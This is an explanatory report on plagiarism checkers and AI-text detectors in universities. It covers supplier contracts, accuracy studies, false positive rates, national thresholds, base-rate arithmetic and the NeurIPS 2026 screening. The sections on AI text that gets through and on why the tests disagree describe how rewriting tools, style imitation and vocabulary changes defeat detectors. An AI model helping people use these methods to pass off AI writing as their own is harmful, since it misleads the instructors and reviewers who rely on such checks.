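Some contracts already deal with AI training. University of Ottawa's *5A* (2025), a published contract clause, lets Turnitin use submissions to improve or develop products, including AI products, without identifying anyone. Turnitin may train its AI detector on submissions only if the customer has switched the detector on and does not keep its papers in a private store. It may not pass submissions to other companies to train AI models. A university with this clause may therefore be agreeing to the training when it turns on the detector.

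Turnitin planned to change its agreement with individual users on 14 July 2026, and the new version covered the use of AI tools on student submissions. British sector bodies intervened on 13 July, and Turnitin paused the change, as Piatt (2026) told staff at the University of Sussex in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*. The company later ruled out any change before 1 September 2027 (Carrillo, 2026, *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*). It promised Queen's University in Canada at least 30 days' notice of changes after that date (Reilly, 2026, *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*).

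The postponement did not satisfy Southampton, which gave the plan as its reason for leaving, since Turnitin still intended to return to it and customers would have to accept the new terms. By late November University College London was also reviewing its use of the software, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Turnitin denied training its writing assistant, Clarity, on student work, but said that it may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. Anonymising an essay protects the writer's privacy but does not transfer the writer's rights. Dickinson (2026), in *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays*, argued that neither anonymising the essays nor relying on university regulations answers the copyright question.

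### What to settle before the first upload

Only the university can negotiate with the supplier, so its contract matters more than the terms a student accepts on screen. Turnitin's user agreement still requires acceptance "without modification", much as it did when the four students sued. Outside the European Union, it also gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use papers to provide and improve its services. The university's contract should override any terms students accept and limit the supplier to checking the paper. The university should decide separately whether to allow training on papers, and turning on the detector should not grant that permission.

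The contract should also fix how long the supplier keeps each paper. These periods are negotiable with at least some suppliers. UNIwise's *Data Retention* says that each institution's data processing agreement sets them for UNIwise's own checker. A plagiarism checker must keep papers for years to be useful, but a university could reasonably require an AI detector to delete the text as soon as it has returned a score.

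Some Turnitin licences let a university choose between a private store, which only its own users can search, and the global one, according to Turnitin's *Data Privacy*. The private store gives the university more control, but lecturers elsewhere can't use it to catch a copied essay. Students cannot easily correct a bad choice by the university later, because Turnitin refers deletion requests to their institution. The university needs a named person to handle those requests and a deadline by which the supplier must act on them.

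Thirty days' notice of new terms is too short for a university that has already set its assessments for the year. Southampton has allowed itself most of an academic year to move. A university could ask for a full year's notice and the right to leave without penalty if it objects. The contract should also state what happens to stored papers when it ends, because a perpetual licence could otherwise outlast the subscription. Papers are harder to withdraw from a trained model than from a database, so the university has to settle whether they may be used for training before it uploads any.

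## Testing how often the tool is wrong

A university cannot learn from even a good contract how often the software will be wrong about its own students. To measure that, testers need texts whose origin they know. For a plagiarism checker, they can write essays and plant copied passages in them. For an AI detector, they need AI text they generated themselves and writing that is certainly human, so most of the better tests use human texts from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

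### What plagiarism checkers missed and wrongly matched

In 1999 a writer named Denhart uploaded his senior thesis to three early plagiarism checkers, along with a short essay made of lightly reworded sentences from four well-known authors. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) reports that the systems mishandled properly quoted passages and missed many of the copied sentences. Larger tests over the next twenty years kept finding both faults.

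Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media and computing at HTW Berlin, ran seven tests of plagiarism-detection software between 2004 and 2013. Her team wrote short essays, some original and some copied in known ways, and submitted them to each system. In 2010 the best of 26 systems scored between 60 and 70%. Many had become worse at recognising copied text that had been slightly edited, for example by changing the word order, according to HTW Berlin's *Results of the Plagiarism Detection System Test 2010*.

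In *Plagiarism Detection Software Test 2013*, Weber-Wulff, Möller and colleagues (2013) scored 15 systems on 26 texts worth five points each. Urkund earned 73% of the points, Turnitin and Copyscape earned 67%, and five systems earned less than half. A university that chose the best system for each text would still have earned only 102 of the 130 points, because the systems generally missed translated passages and copying from Google Books.

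The systems also matched text that nobody had copied. PlagTracker reported an original German essay on Alpha Centauri as 77% plagiarised because it shared stock phrases with a Douglas Adams book and with Wikipedia's article on Mars. Compilatio scored an original essay on Stieg Larsson at 11%, partly because it contained the words "Stieg Larsson was born in 1954". These mistakes were clear in the full reports, but a lecturer who read only the percentage would miss them.

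The testers assumed in their scoring that the percentages were reliable, so systems that reported high ones scored better, including some whose links no longer worked. A few systems gave a different answer when the team ran the same paper again. The ranking is therefore rough, as the team warned.

The 2020 comparison covered 15 systems and eight languages. Foltýnek, Weber-Wulff and seven colleagues copied text in four ways (word for word, with synonyms, by paraphrase and by translation) and scored each system from 0 to 5 on how much it found. For passages from Wikipedia, Turnitin scored 4.9 on pasted text, 4.2 on text with synonyms swapped in and 2.0 on paraphrases. Across all the sources, including articles and student theses, it scored 2.8 on pasted text and 0.3 on translations.

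The text was copied word for word both times, so the drop from 4.9 to 2.8 probably happened because some sources were missing from the database. Only one system, StrikePlagiarism.com, found a 2010 Czech student thesis that was freely available on a university website. Language mattered for the same reason. Turnitin averaged 3.7 in English and 1.2 in Latvian.

No system reached the average of 3.75 that the team required for the label "useful". Turnitin, Urkund and three others were rated "partially useful". Some of the researchers help run conferences that receive money from four of those five companies. They declared this interest, and the team published its test materials. The team left out sources behind paywalls because a rival supplier considered Turnitin's access to publishers' databases unfair, so the test probably understates what Turnitin would find in subjects where students copy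 from journals.

Both teams told universities to have an experienced person read each report and never to decide a case on the percentage. Foltýnek and colleagues wanted suppliers to replace that single figure with measures such as the number of matching passages and the length of the longest. The 2013 team advised buying at least two systems, since each finds different things. They also advised against screening every paper, except perhaps those of first-year students as a teaching exercise. Weber-Wulff (2019), in *Plagiarism detectors are a crutch, and a problem*, was still urging academics and journal editors to read more carefully instead of trusting software to catch copying.

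### The first tests of AI detectors

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its own detector on 31 January 2023. It recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, according to *AI Correction* (2023), so it flagged AI texts at less than three times the rate of human ones. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a notice added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

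In the most quoted test, published the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam, through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, according to Schnell. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector. After the team used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

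In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 12 public AI detectors and two commercial ones, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. Their texts included human writing, machine translations of human writing, ChatGPT output, and ChatGPT output reworked by a person or a paraphrasing program. They judged the tools "neither accurate nor reliable". Turnitin did best. According to Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023), GPTZero wrongly flagged three human texts and missed 4 of 18 AI texts and 12 of 18 edited ones. Content at Scale, one of four companies then claiming to have the best detector on the market, identified none of the AI texts.

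The 14 tools erred mostly by classifying AI text as human, while the seven detectors in Liang's study wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native English speakers. The results are compatible because those seven detectors were almost always right about essays by native speakers. An average over all writers can look acceptable even when the error rate for one group is very high.

In 2026, Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* still used Liang's figure as evidence against the detectors that British universities rely on now, although the tools Liang tested have since been replaced. Schnell warns that a 2023 result may not hold for current systems, and newer tests show that for some products it does not.

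### Human writing wrongly flagged

Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, published before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It ran them through the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026, at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

A result of 0 out of 495 does not mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 495 independent passages all come back clean is

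$$(1-p)^{495}$$

If the tool's error rate were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no errors in Epoch AI's 495 passages would be about 5%. Finding no errors therefore makes a rate much above 0.6% unlikely, but is consistent with any lower rate. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. The passages were not fully independent, because each author supplied five. If an author's five passages always passed or failed together, there would in effect be only 99 texts and the limit would be about 3%.

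*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero on writing closer to students' work than the texts of established authors. It covered 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The study counted an essay only when GPTZero classed it as AI-written with high confidence. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 application deadline, so almost no applicants in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 cycles could have used it, and GPTZero flagged virtually none of their essays. From 2023 the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose by around 20 percentage points a year, reaching 56% in 2025. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but their main results also held with Pangram.

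Three more studies published in 2026 included human writing from before ChatGPT:

- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used the abstracts of scholarly articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology.
- Patrick Traynor and colleagues took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences and tested the five most popular commercial detectors, according to University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026).
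- Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original and its professionally edited version. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three. They tested 13 detectors that researchers have released publicly, not the commercial products that universities buy.

| Study | Human texts | Detectors | Share wrongly flagged |
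|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 published passages | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% each |
| Epoch AI | the same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | admissions essays, 2020–22 | GPTZero | almost none |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% each |
| University of Florida | about 6,000 conference papers | five commercial detectors | 0.05% to 68.6% |
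| Park and colleagues | unedited documents, 2018–22 | 13 research detectors | 0% to 100% |

Most of the spread in these rates comes from the choice of product. On 6,000 papers, a rate of 0.05% means three wrong flags and a rate of 68.6% means more than 4,000. Traynor's team concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", although two of the five they tested performed well on unaltered text. Their conclusion fits the market as a whole, but a university buys one product and needs the rate of wrong flags for that product.

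Free detectors are much less reliable. In Park's test, the four that score text by the predictability of each word flagged at least 99.8% of the documents, RoBERTa flagged 93%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. The team ran every detector as released, so some may have used a cut-off that does not suit academic prose. According to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian and Imas found that RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 30 and 78% of human texts. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li found that seven research detectors did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text when held to a low false positive rate.

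Karr's team also asked a small general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge the abstracts. It flagged 46.7% of those from 2013–15 as AI-written, though no chatbot could have written them. The strongest general-purpose models do far better, but an instructor who asks whichever chatbot is available may get an answer little better than chance.

### Flags that nobody can check

Testers can't be sure that recent texts were written without AI. At the same setting that produced no flags on the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 14.9% of 336 abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues say these are not false positive rates, because some of the scholars had probably used AI.

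The rates varied sharply by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology ones. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may react to the way they write. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which favours the first explanation. However, the researchers found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which could lead Pangram to flag theologians more often. But they calculated this from a mix of human originals and AI rewrites, so the pattern may only reflect the vocabulary AI prefers.

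### Students who write in a second language

Isley and colleagues looked for the bias that Liang had reported and found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English tests, more often than others. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The 2025 essays alone can't show whether that gap came from bias or from heavier use of AI, but the essays from before ChatGPT make heavier use the better explanation. But the study tested only one detector, at a strict setting, on applicants to a competitive programme who needed good English to apply.

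Their finding does not show that other products are accurate. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai, which had the highest error rate in Epoch AI's test, wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles.

Park's paired documents show that correcting a writer's English can change a detector's result. Each pair held a non-native speaker's original and a version revised by a native-speaking editor, whose company allowed AI only for catching mechanical errors. Among documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the share wrongly flagged by the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share wrongly flagged by another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A student who pays a proofreader could therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on the detector. The study cannot show whether detectors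 wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones, because all its writers were non-native.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that the variety of students sets a limit that better engineering cannot remove. A detector doesn't know how a particular student normally writes, so it cannot allow for students whose natural style is close to that of AI. Garland measures closeness with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose a share *π* of students write within a distance *δ* of AI text, and the detector catches a share *β* of AI text. Then

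$$\text{average false positive rate} \ge \pi\,(\beta-\delta)$$

Suppose 10% of students write so much like AI that any detector's chance of flagging their work is within 5 percentage points of its chance of flagging AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI text would then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' essays. That is at least 7.5% of all essays students wrote themselves, or 750 in every 10,000.

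The inequality is sound, but nobody has measured *π* or *δ* in a real student body, and Garland relied partly on Liang's 61.3% to argue that his values were plausible. The same mathematics also shows that the distance between a group's writing and AI text must be at least the detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate for that group. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all the plainly prompted AI text and flagged no human passages, which puts the distance close to 1 for the writers in that test. When students all summarise the same article in a few hundred words, their writing may be much closer to AI text, and Garland expects detectors to do worst on such narrow tasks.

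### AI text that gets through

Detectors easily catch AI text when the student makes no effort to hide it. Epoch AI gave three leading models short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages. Epoch AI also showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, missing 24 to 29%. Most students have old essays they could use this way, so the second test is closer to what a careful cheat would do.

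Other methods of evading detection worked better. When Traynor's team asked a model to use more complex vocabulary, the detectors became much less reliable. After Karr's team ran its AI-written abstracts through a rewriting tool called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of them.

Detectors are harder to score on text that a student writes and AI then improves. Karr's team gave a model human-written abstracts and asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. If a course allows such help, all of these flags are false positives, but if the course forbids it, the detectors missed between 20% and 62% of the violations. Karr and colleagues treat the edits as a stand-in for permitted help, but their prompt went well beyond correcting grammar,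 and many courses would not allow it.

### Why the tests disagree

The results conflict partly because the tests were run at different times and used different tools to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram kept working when they used rewriting tools, while GPTZero missed about half of the texts. In Karr's later test, both failed almost completely. Rewriting tools change as fast as detectors do, so a result against one is weak evidence about the next. Epoch AI notes that suppliers can update a detector without notice, so a published figure may describe a version that no longer exists.

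Text length may explain some of the remaining difference. Karr's abstracts averaged about 180 words before the rewriting tool changed them and 229 afterward, while Epoch AI's passages ran to about 500. Detectors have less text to analyze in a short passage, and Turnitin doubled its minimum length to 300 words soon after launch. A test on long essays therefore doesn't show how accurate a detector will be when instructors use it on short weekly responses.

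Researchers also count errors differently. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted that label as a miss. Counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%. The threshold for flagging a text as AI usually matters too, though not always by much. When Karr's team raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram's miss rate on AI rewrites rose only from 10.5% to 13.8%, probably because Pangram scores most texts near one end of the scale or the other.

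A supplier can also quote separate error rates for documents and sentences. Pudasaini and colleagues note that Turnitin reports wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of documents but fewer than 4% of sentences. One wrongly highlighted sentence in a human-written essay of 50 sentences would be consistent with both claims. An instructor who points to one highlighted sentence as evidence is therefore relying on the weaker 4% figure.

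No writing habit reliably avoids a flag. Richer vocabulary lowered the chance of a flag in Liang's and Traynor's tests, but academic vocabulary went with higher detector scores in Karr's results. A university therefore cannot sensibly tell students worried about being flagged to write more simply or more elaborately.

### Testing on the university's own essays

A university can use published tests to rule out bad detectors, but not to predict how a good one will perform on its own courses. Few universities seem to have checked this. Aformeziem reports that the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales found that one university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

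Garland proposes a test that a university can run before it adopts a detector. Staff collect work that students certainly wrote themselves, sort it by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task, and record how much of each group's work the detector flags. They then run AI-written answers to the same tasks through the detector, because one that flags nothing would have no false positives but would also miss all AI-written work.

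Most universities already have suitable human writing in their archives, in essays submitted before November 2022. Taking one essay from each student keeps the results independent. Staff should remove names and check that the contract bars the supplier from keeping the texts or training on them. If a supplier already holds these essays, it may have trained the detector on them, which would make the results look better than they should. Staff can check for this by including some essays that have never been through the supplier's system.

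The sample has to be larger than most people would expect. By the same rule of dividing 3 by the number of texts, if none of 300 essays is flagged, a university can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 600 essays with no flags, and 0.1% takes 3,000. Each group needs its own sample of this size. To have a good chance of noticing that the detector wrongly flags 3% of one group and 1% of another, a university would need nearly 800 essays from each. For a small programme, it may have to combine several years' essays or accept that it cannot know.

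To produce AI-written samples, staff can give the university's real assignment questions to the models that students use now. Some samples should come from a plain prompt, some from a request to imitate an old essay, and others should go through a rewriting tool. The test should also include human essays that AI has polished and essays with one AI paragraph, with a separate count for each kind. What counts as an error in these mixed cases depends on the course rules, so staff should write the rules down before they see the scores.

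The testers should use an ordinary account and the settings that instructors will use. In the 2020 comparison of plagiarism checkers, the companies knew that a test was coming but not when the researchers would submit the documents. A university can also keep the submission date from its supplier. It should record the detector's version and rerun the test after every major update, so it needs to prevent the supplier from accessing the test essays between runs.

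Plagiarism checkers are worth testing locally too, though on a smaller scale. Staff can copy passages from the sources their students use, including local-language books, paywalled journals and old dissertations, and see which passages the software finds.

The test measures a detector's error rate, but what rate to accept is a policy decision. A detector may meet the accepted rate on long history essays but not on short lab reports, in which case Garland would allow it only for the history essays. Essays from before ChatGPT will become less useful for testing as students' writing changes, so a university that keeps using a detector could add a few hundred new essays each year, written under supervision by student volunteers.

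## Choosing a threshold and working out what a flag means

Once a university knows how often a detector is wrong, it has to decide which scores staff should act on and how. Regulators and universities faced the same choice with plagiarism checkers, and many wrote a percentage into their rules.

### Similarity percentages in the rules

India has national thresholds. The University Grants Commission's *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions* (2018) sorts plagiarism into four levels by similarity alone. Scroll.in's *HRD ministry notifies new regulations on plagiarism* lists the penalties for students.

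| Level | Similarity | Penalty for a student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 10% | none |
| 1 | above 10%, up to 40% | must submit a revised paper within six months |
| 2 | above 40%, up to 60% | may not submit a revised paper for a year |
| 3 | above 60% | loses registration for the programme |

The penalty therefore depends on what staff leave out of the count. *Guidelines Plagiarism Verification*, a document on the website of the University of Delhi's mathematics department, excludes attributed quotations, references, standard equations, the researcher's own published papers and chance matches of up to 14 consecutive words. The supervisor can recommend further exclusions. Suppose 24% of a thesis matches other texts, and 16 of those percentage points come from quotations and the student's own articles. The thesis scores 8% with the exclusions and carries no penalty, but without them the student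 has committed Level 1 plagiarism.

Some Chinese universities also grade misconduct by similarity percentage. Nankai University's *统计与数据科学学院本科毕业论文（设计）"查重"工作实施方案细则*, the rules for undergraduate theses in statistics, classes similarity of 20 to 30% as mild misconduct, 30 to 40% as moderate, and 40% or more as severe, with a grade of zero. These labels apply only after the supervisor has reviewed the report, which protects honest students better than any choice of percentage could. A teaching committee settles disputes.

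A fixed percentage can miss copying in long documents and flag legitimate text in short ones. In an 80,000-word doctoral thesis, 10% is 8,000 words, so a student could copy most of a chapter and stay within India's Level 0. In a 4,000-word paper the same limit is 400 words, which a law student might reach by reproducing a few statutes if nobody excludes them from the count.

### China's limits on AI scores

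Chinese universities have extended these limits to AI scores. Tianjin University of Science and Technology set a maximum of 40% for undergraduate theses in 2024 (CGTN, 2025). Hu and Zhang, who interviewed dozens of students for *Universities' AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* (2026), reported that by June 2026 many universities had warning lines between 20 and 40% for undergraduates and often stricter ones for postgraduates. Zhang Linghan, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Xinhua that universities chose percentages because they are easy to administer and may deter students, but that the limits lack strong scientific support (*As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses*, 2026).

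In autumn 2025, Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics screened 36 theses for AI-generated text, taking a provisional threshold from other universities' pass marks, according to its *关于对2025年下半年申请学位研究生学位论文AIGC检测结果的通报*. In *关于进一步加强研究生学位论文学术不端行为检测工作的通知* (2025), issued that October, it set its own limits of 15% for doctoral theses, 20% for full-time master's theses and 25% for part-time ones. It justified the differences by how much originality each degree demands, but gave no error rate for any of the limits.

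Universities also differ in what they do when a thesis exceeds the limit. *畢業論文AI偵測超標會擋答辯？* (Lin, 2026) compares three universities, and Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?* (2026) lists others.

| University | AI score a thesis must not exceed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 20% in the humanities, 15% in science and medicine | not stated |
| Lanzhou Finance and Economics | 15 to 25%, by degree | revise and retest before outside review |
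| Jimei, finance school | must be below 30% | revise; no defence or archiving until it passes |
| Zhejiang Science and Technology | must be below 40% | no defence until a retest or objection succeeds |
| Shandong Finance and Economics | 40%, as a reference | revise, with no retest |

A student whose thesis scores 35% could go straight to a defence in Zhejiang but not at Jimei. Beijing Normal University (2026) limits similarity to 15% in principle, but avoids this problem with the AI result by treating it as a probabilistic estimate, for reference only, and not using it to judge originality.

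Few students exceeded the Lanzhou limits. The university's *2026年上半年研究生学位论文评查情况通报* (2026) reports that 1,048 postgraduates submitted theses in the first half of 2026, of which 28 failed on similarity and 23 on the AI score. All of them passed after revision. A pass on the second test is weak evidence about who wrote the thesis. Some of the 23 may have replaced AI text with their own, but students can also lower a score without doing any more of the thinking. Wu Junwei, a student in Zhejiang, said that he wrote his thesis himself and that it scored 60%. He spent several days rewording it and brought the score below 10%. Another student told Hu and Zhang that a detector had flagged descriptions of experiments the student had carried out alone. Revising and retesting cost 780 yuan, about $110.

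Hu and Zhang also submitted an article written entirely by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to several commercial detectors, and one of them scored it at 0%. So the same limit can hold up Wu and let a fully AI-written thesis through. Single cases like these don't give an error rate, but a university that had measured its error rates would know how common such cases were.

A limit can also miss what the university wants to forbid. East China Normal University initially set a 20% limit on directly generated content, meaning AI text that a student used unchanged. Wang Feng, a dean there, told Xinhua that text students had revised and adapted should not count. A detector cannot tell unchanged text from revised text because it has no record of what the AI first produced, so a 20% AI score does not mean that 20% of the text is unrevised AI output. Wang also warned that scientific writing is often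 formulaic. Sichuan's tighter limit for science students may therefore apply to the students whose own writing most resembles AI text.

### Starting from the errors

Turnitin added an asterisk to scores below 20%, to mark them as less reliable, after finding a "higher incidence of false positives" among those documents, Higher Ed Dive reported. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, did not publish the rate. It makes sense that low scores are less reliable. With Turnitin's sentence error rate of just under 4%, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would contain about two wrongly highlighted sentences on average, for a score of 4%. A score of 20% would require ten such sentences, which is unlikely unless the student's style misleads the detector throughout.

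A limit of 15% would fall in the range where Turnitin does not show a number. Lanzhou uses a detector from CNKI, a Chinese academic database company, and its low scores may be more dependable than Turnitin's. But the university should have evidence of that before it delays a student's degree.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes a general method for choosing a threshold. The university first sets a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. Staff then run texts that people certainly wrote through each detector and raise its threshold until it flags no more than that share of them. Finally, they measure how much AI text each detector misses at its new threshold. This lets the university compare detectors even though the same raw score, such as 0.9, may mean something quite different in different products.

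The test of the method used 1,992 passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set of the same size. The table gives the share of AI passages that each detector missed, from the easiest model to detect to the hardest.

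| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1 to 0.35% | 0.05 to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8 to 23% | 0.4 to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2 to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. Those passages evidently had scores at the very top of its scale. To meet a 0.5% cap on false flags, the threshold had to be so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. Under a 1% cap, those 14 errors were acceptable, and GPTZero did well. The choice between the two caps would therefore determine whether a university could use GPTZero at all.

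Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one text in 10,000, but their sample was too small for it. One wrong flag among their 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, which is what Pangram had under this cap. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of texts, showing that a detector meets a 0.01% cap would take 30,000 human texts without a single flag. Half the passages came from novels, and none were student essays. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which tends to understate the errors. A university repeating the exercise could set the threshold on half of its old essays and check it on the other half.

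They recommended a strict cap for education. A strict threshold would rarely flag light help from a program such as Grammarly, but it would miss more AI writing. How strict it should be depends on how many essays the university checks and how many of the flags would be wrong.

### How many flags are right

When Washington State University dropped Turnitin's AI detection feature, Davis (2026), a vice provost, estimated how many false flags it could produce in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. The university used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 assessments wrongly flagged. This estimate assumes that students wrote every assessment themselves.

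To see how much weight a flag can bear, one also needs to know how many flags are right. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of AI texts the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

Suppose that AI wrote 10% of the papers, about 14,850, and that the detector catches 85% of them. That gives about 12,630 correct flags. Students wrote the other 133,690 or so, and a 1% false positive rate gives about 1,340 wrong flags. So about 10% of the flagged papers are students' own work. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the detector still catching 85%.

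| Base rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 12,630 | 1,340 | 90% |
| 10% | 4% | 12,630 | 5,350 | 70% |
| 2% | 1% | 2,530 | 1,460 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 12,630 | 13 | 99.9% |

Nobody knows the base rate at Washington State, but Turnitin's early figures suggest that 10% was a reasonable guess. Its detector put 9.6% of submissions above 20% in spring 2023, but some of those flags were wrong and some AI papers escaped, so the share flagged is not the base rate itself. If the detector caught 85% and wrongly flagged 1%, the base rate that would produce 9.6% is

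$$b=\frac{0.096-0.01}{0.85-0.01}\approx 0.10$$

If the false positive rate were 4%, the same flags would imply a base rate of about 7%. The share of papers scoring above 80% has since risen about fivefold, so the base rate is probably higher now, which makes a flag more likely to be right. With a base rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, 97% of flags would be right.

The base rate of AI use also varies within a university. In a seminar where students draft their essays in class, hardly anyone may use AI, so a flag there is much less likely to be correct than one in a large online course. The university-wide figure of 90% would therefore overstate the chance that a flagged student in the seminar used AI.

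Raising the threshold usually makes a flag stronger evidence, because it reduces false flags by a larger proportion than correct ones. If a stricter setting catches only 60% of AI papers but cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, the university gets about 8,910 correct flags and 134 false ones, so 98.5% of flags are correct. Compared with the looser setting, it misses about 3,700 more AI papers and falsely flags about 1,200 fewer honest students. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a flag.

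The share of flags that are correct doesn't measure an honest student's risk of being wrongly flagged during a degree. A student who submits 40 assessments, all their own work, has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work and the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is about 4%, and at 0.01% it is 0.4%. The errors probably cluster on students whose style the detector misreads, so most students face a lower risk and a few a much higher one.

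### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 the chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published a full account of how they turned a detector's score into a decision. Position papers argue for a point of view. The chairs had told authors in advance that humans must substantially write each paper and could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors also had to declare any AI use. According to NeurIPS (2026), the chairs worried that authors could produce plausible papers with little effort and leave unpaid reviewers to check them.

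Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags a window if the estimated probability of AI text is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions checked with Pangram, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

The chairs thought this surprisingly high and ran the detector on other papers. None of the 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more. At FAccT 2025, 1% did. In the same NeurIPS track a year earlier, 8.2% of papers scored 100%, and in the 2026 track for datasets and evaluations, only 2.1% did. These results make it unlikely that false positives on academic prose explain the 28.2%. Still, finding no flags in 159 papers is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2%.

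A score of 100% also doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. Pangram might flag every 300-word window even if AI wrote only half of each. The chairs therefore tried shorter windows and tested whether these still caught ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the default windows, all ten papers scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, seven scored at least 90%, and with 50 words none did. The chairs chose 100 words, and that change alone cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. A 90% cut-off therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the window length.

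They then took ten 100-word passages from FAccT 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace them in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading, and flagged the clearly forbidden ones, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage in which AI had completed 20% or less. But ten passages is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged one edited passage in four would make no errors on ten passages about 6% of the time. NeurIPS described the tests as suggestive. In Karr and colleagues' tests, Pangram had flagged most human abstracts after heavier AI editing.

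The chairs set several cut-offs and combined them with other information:

| Score | Other condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | rejected | 22 |
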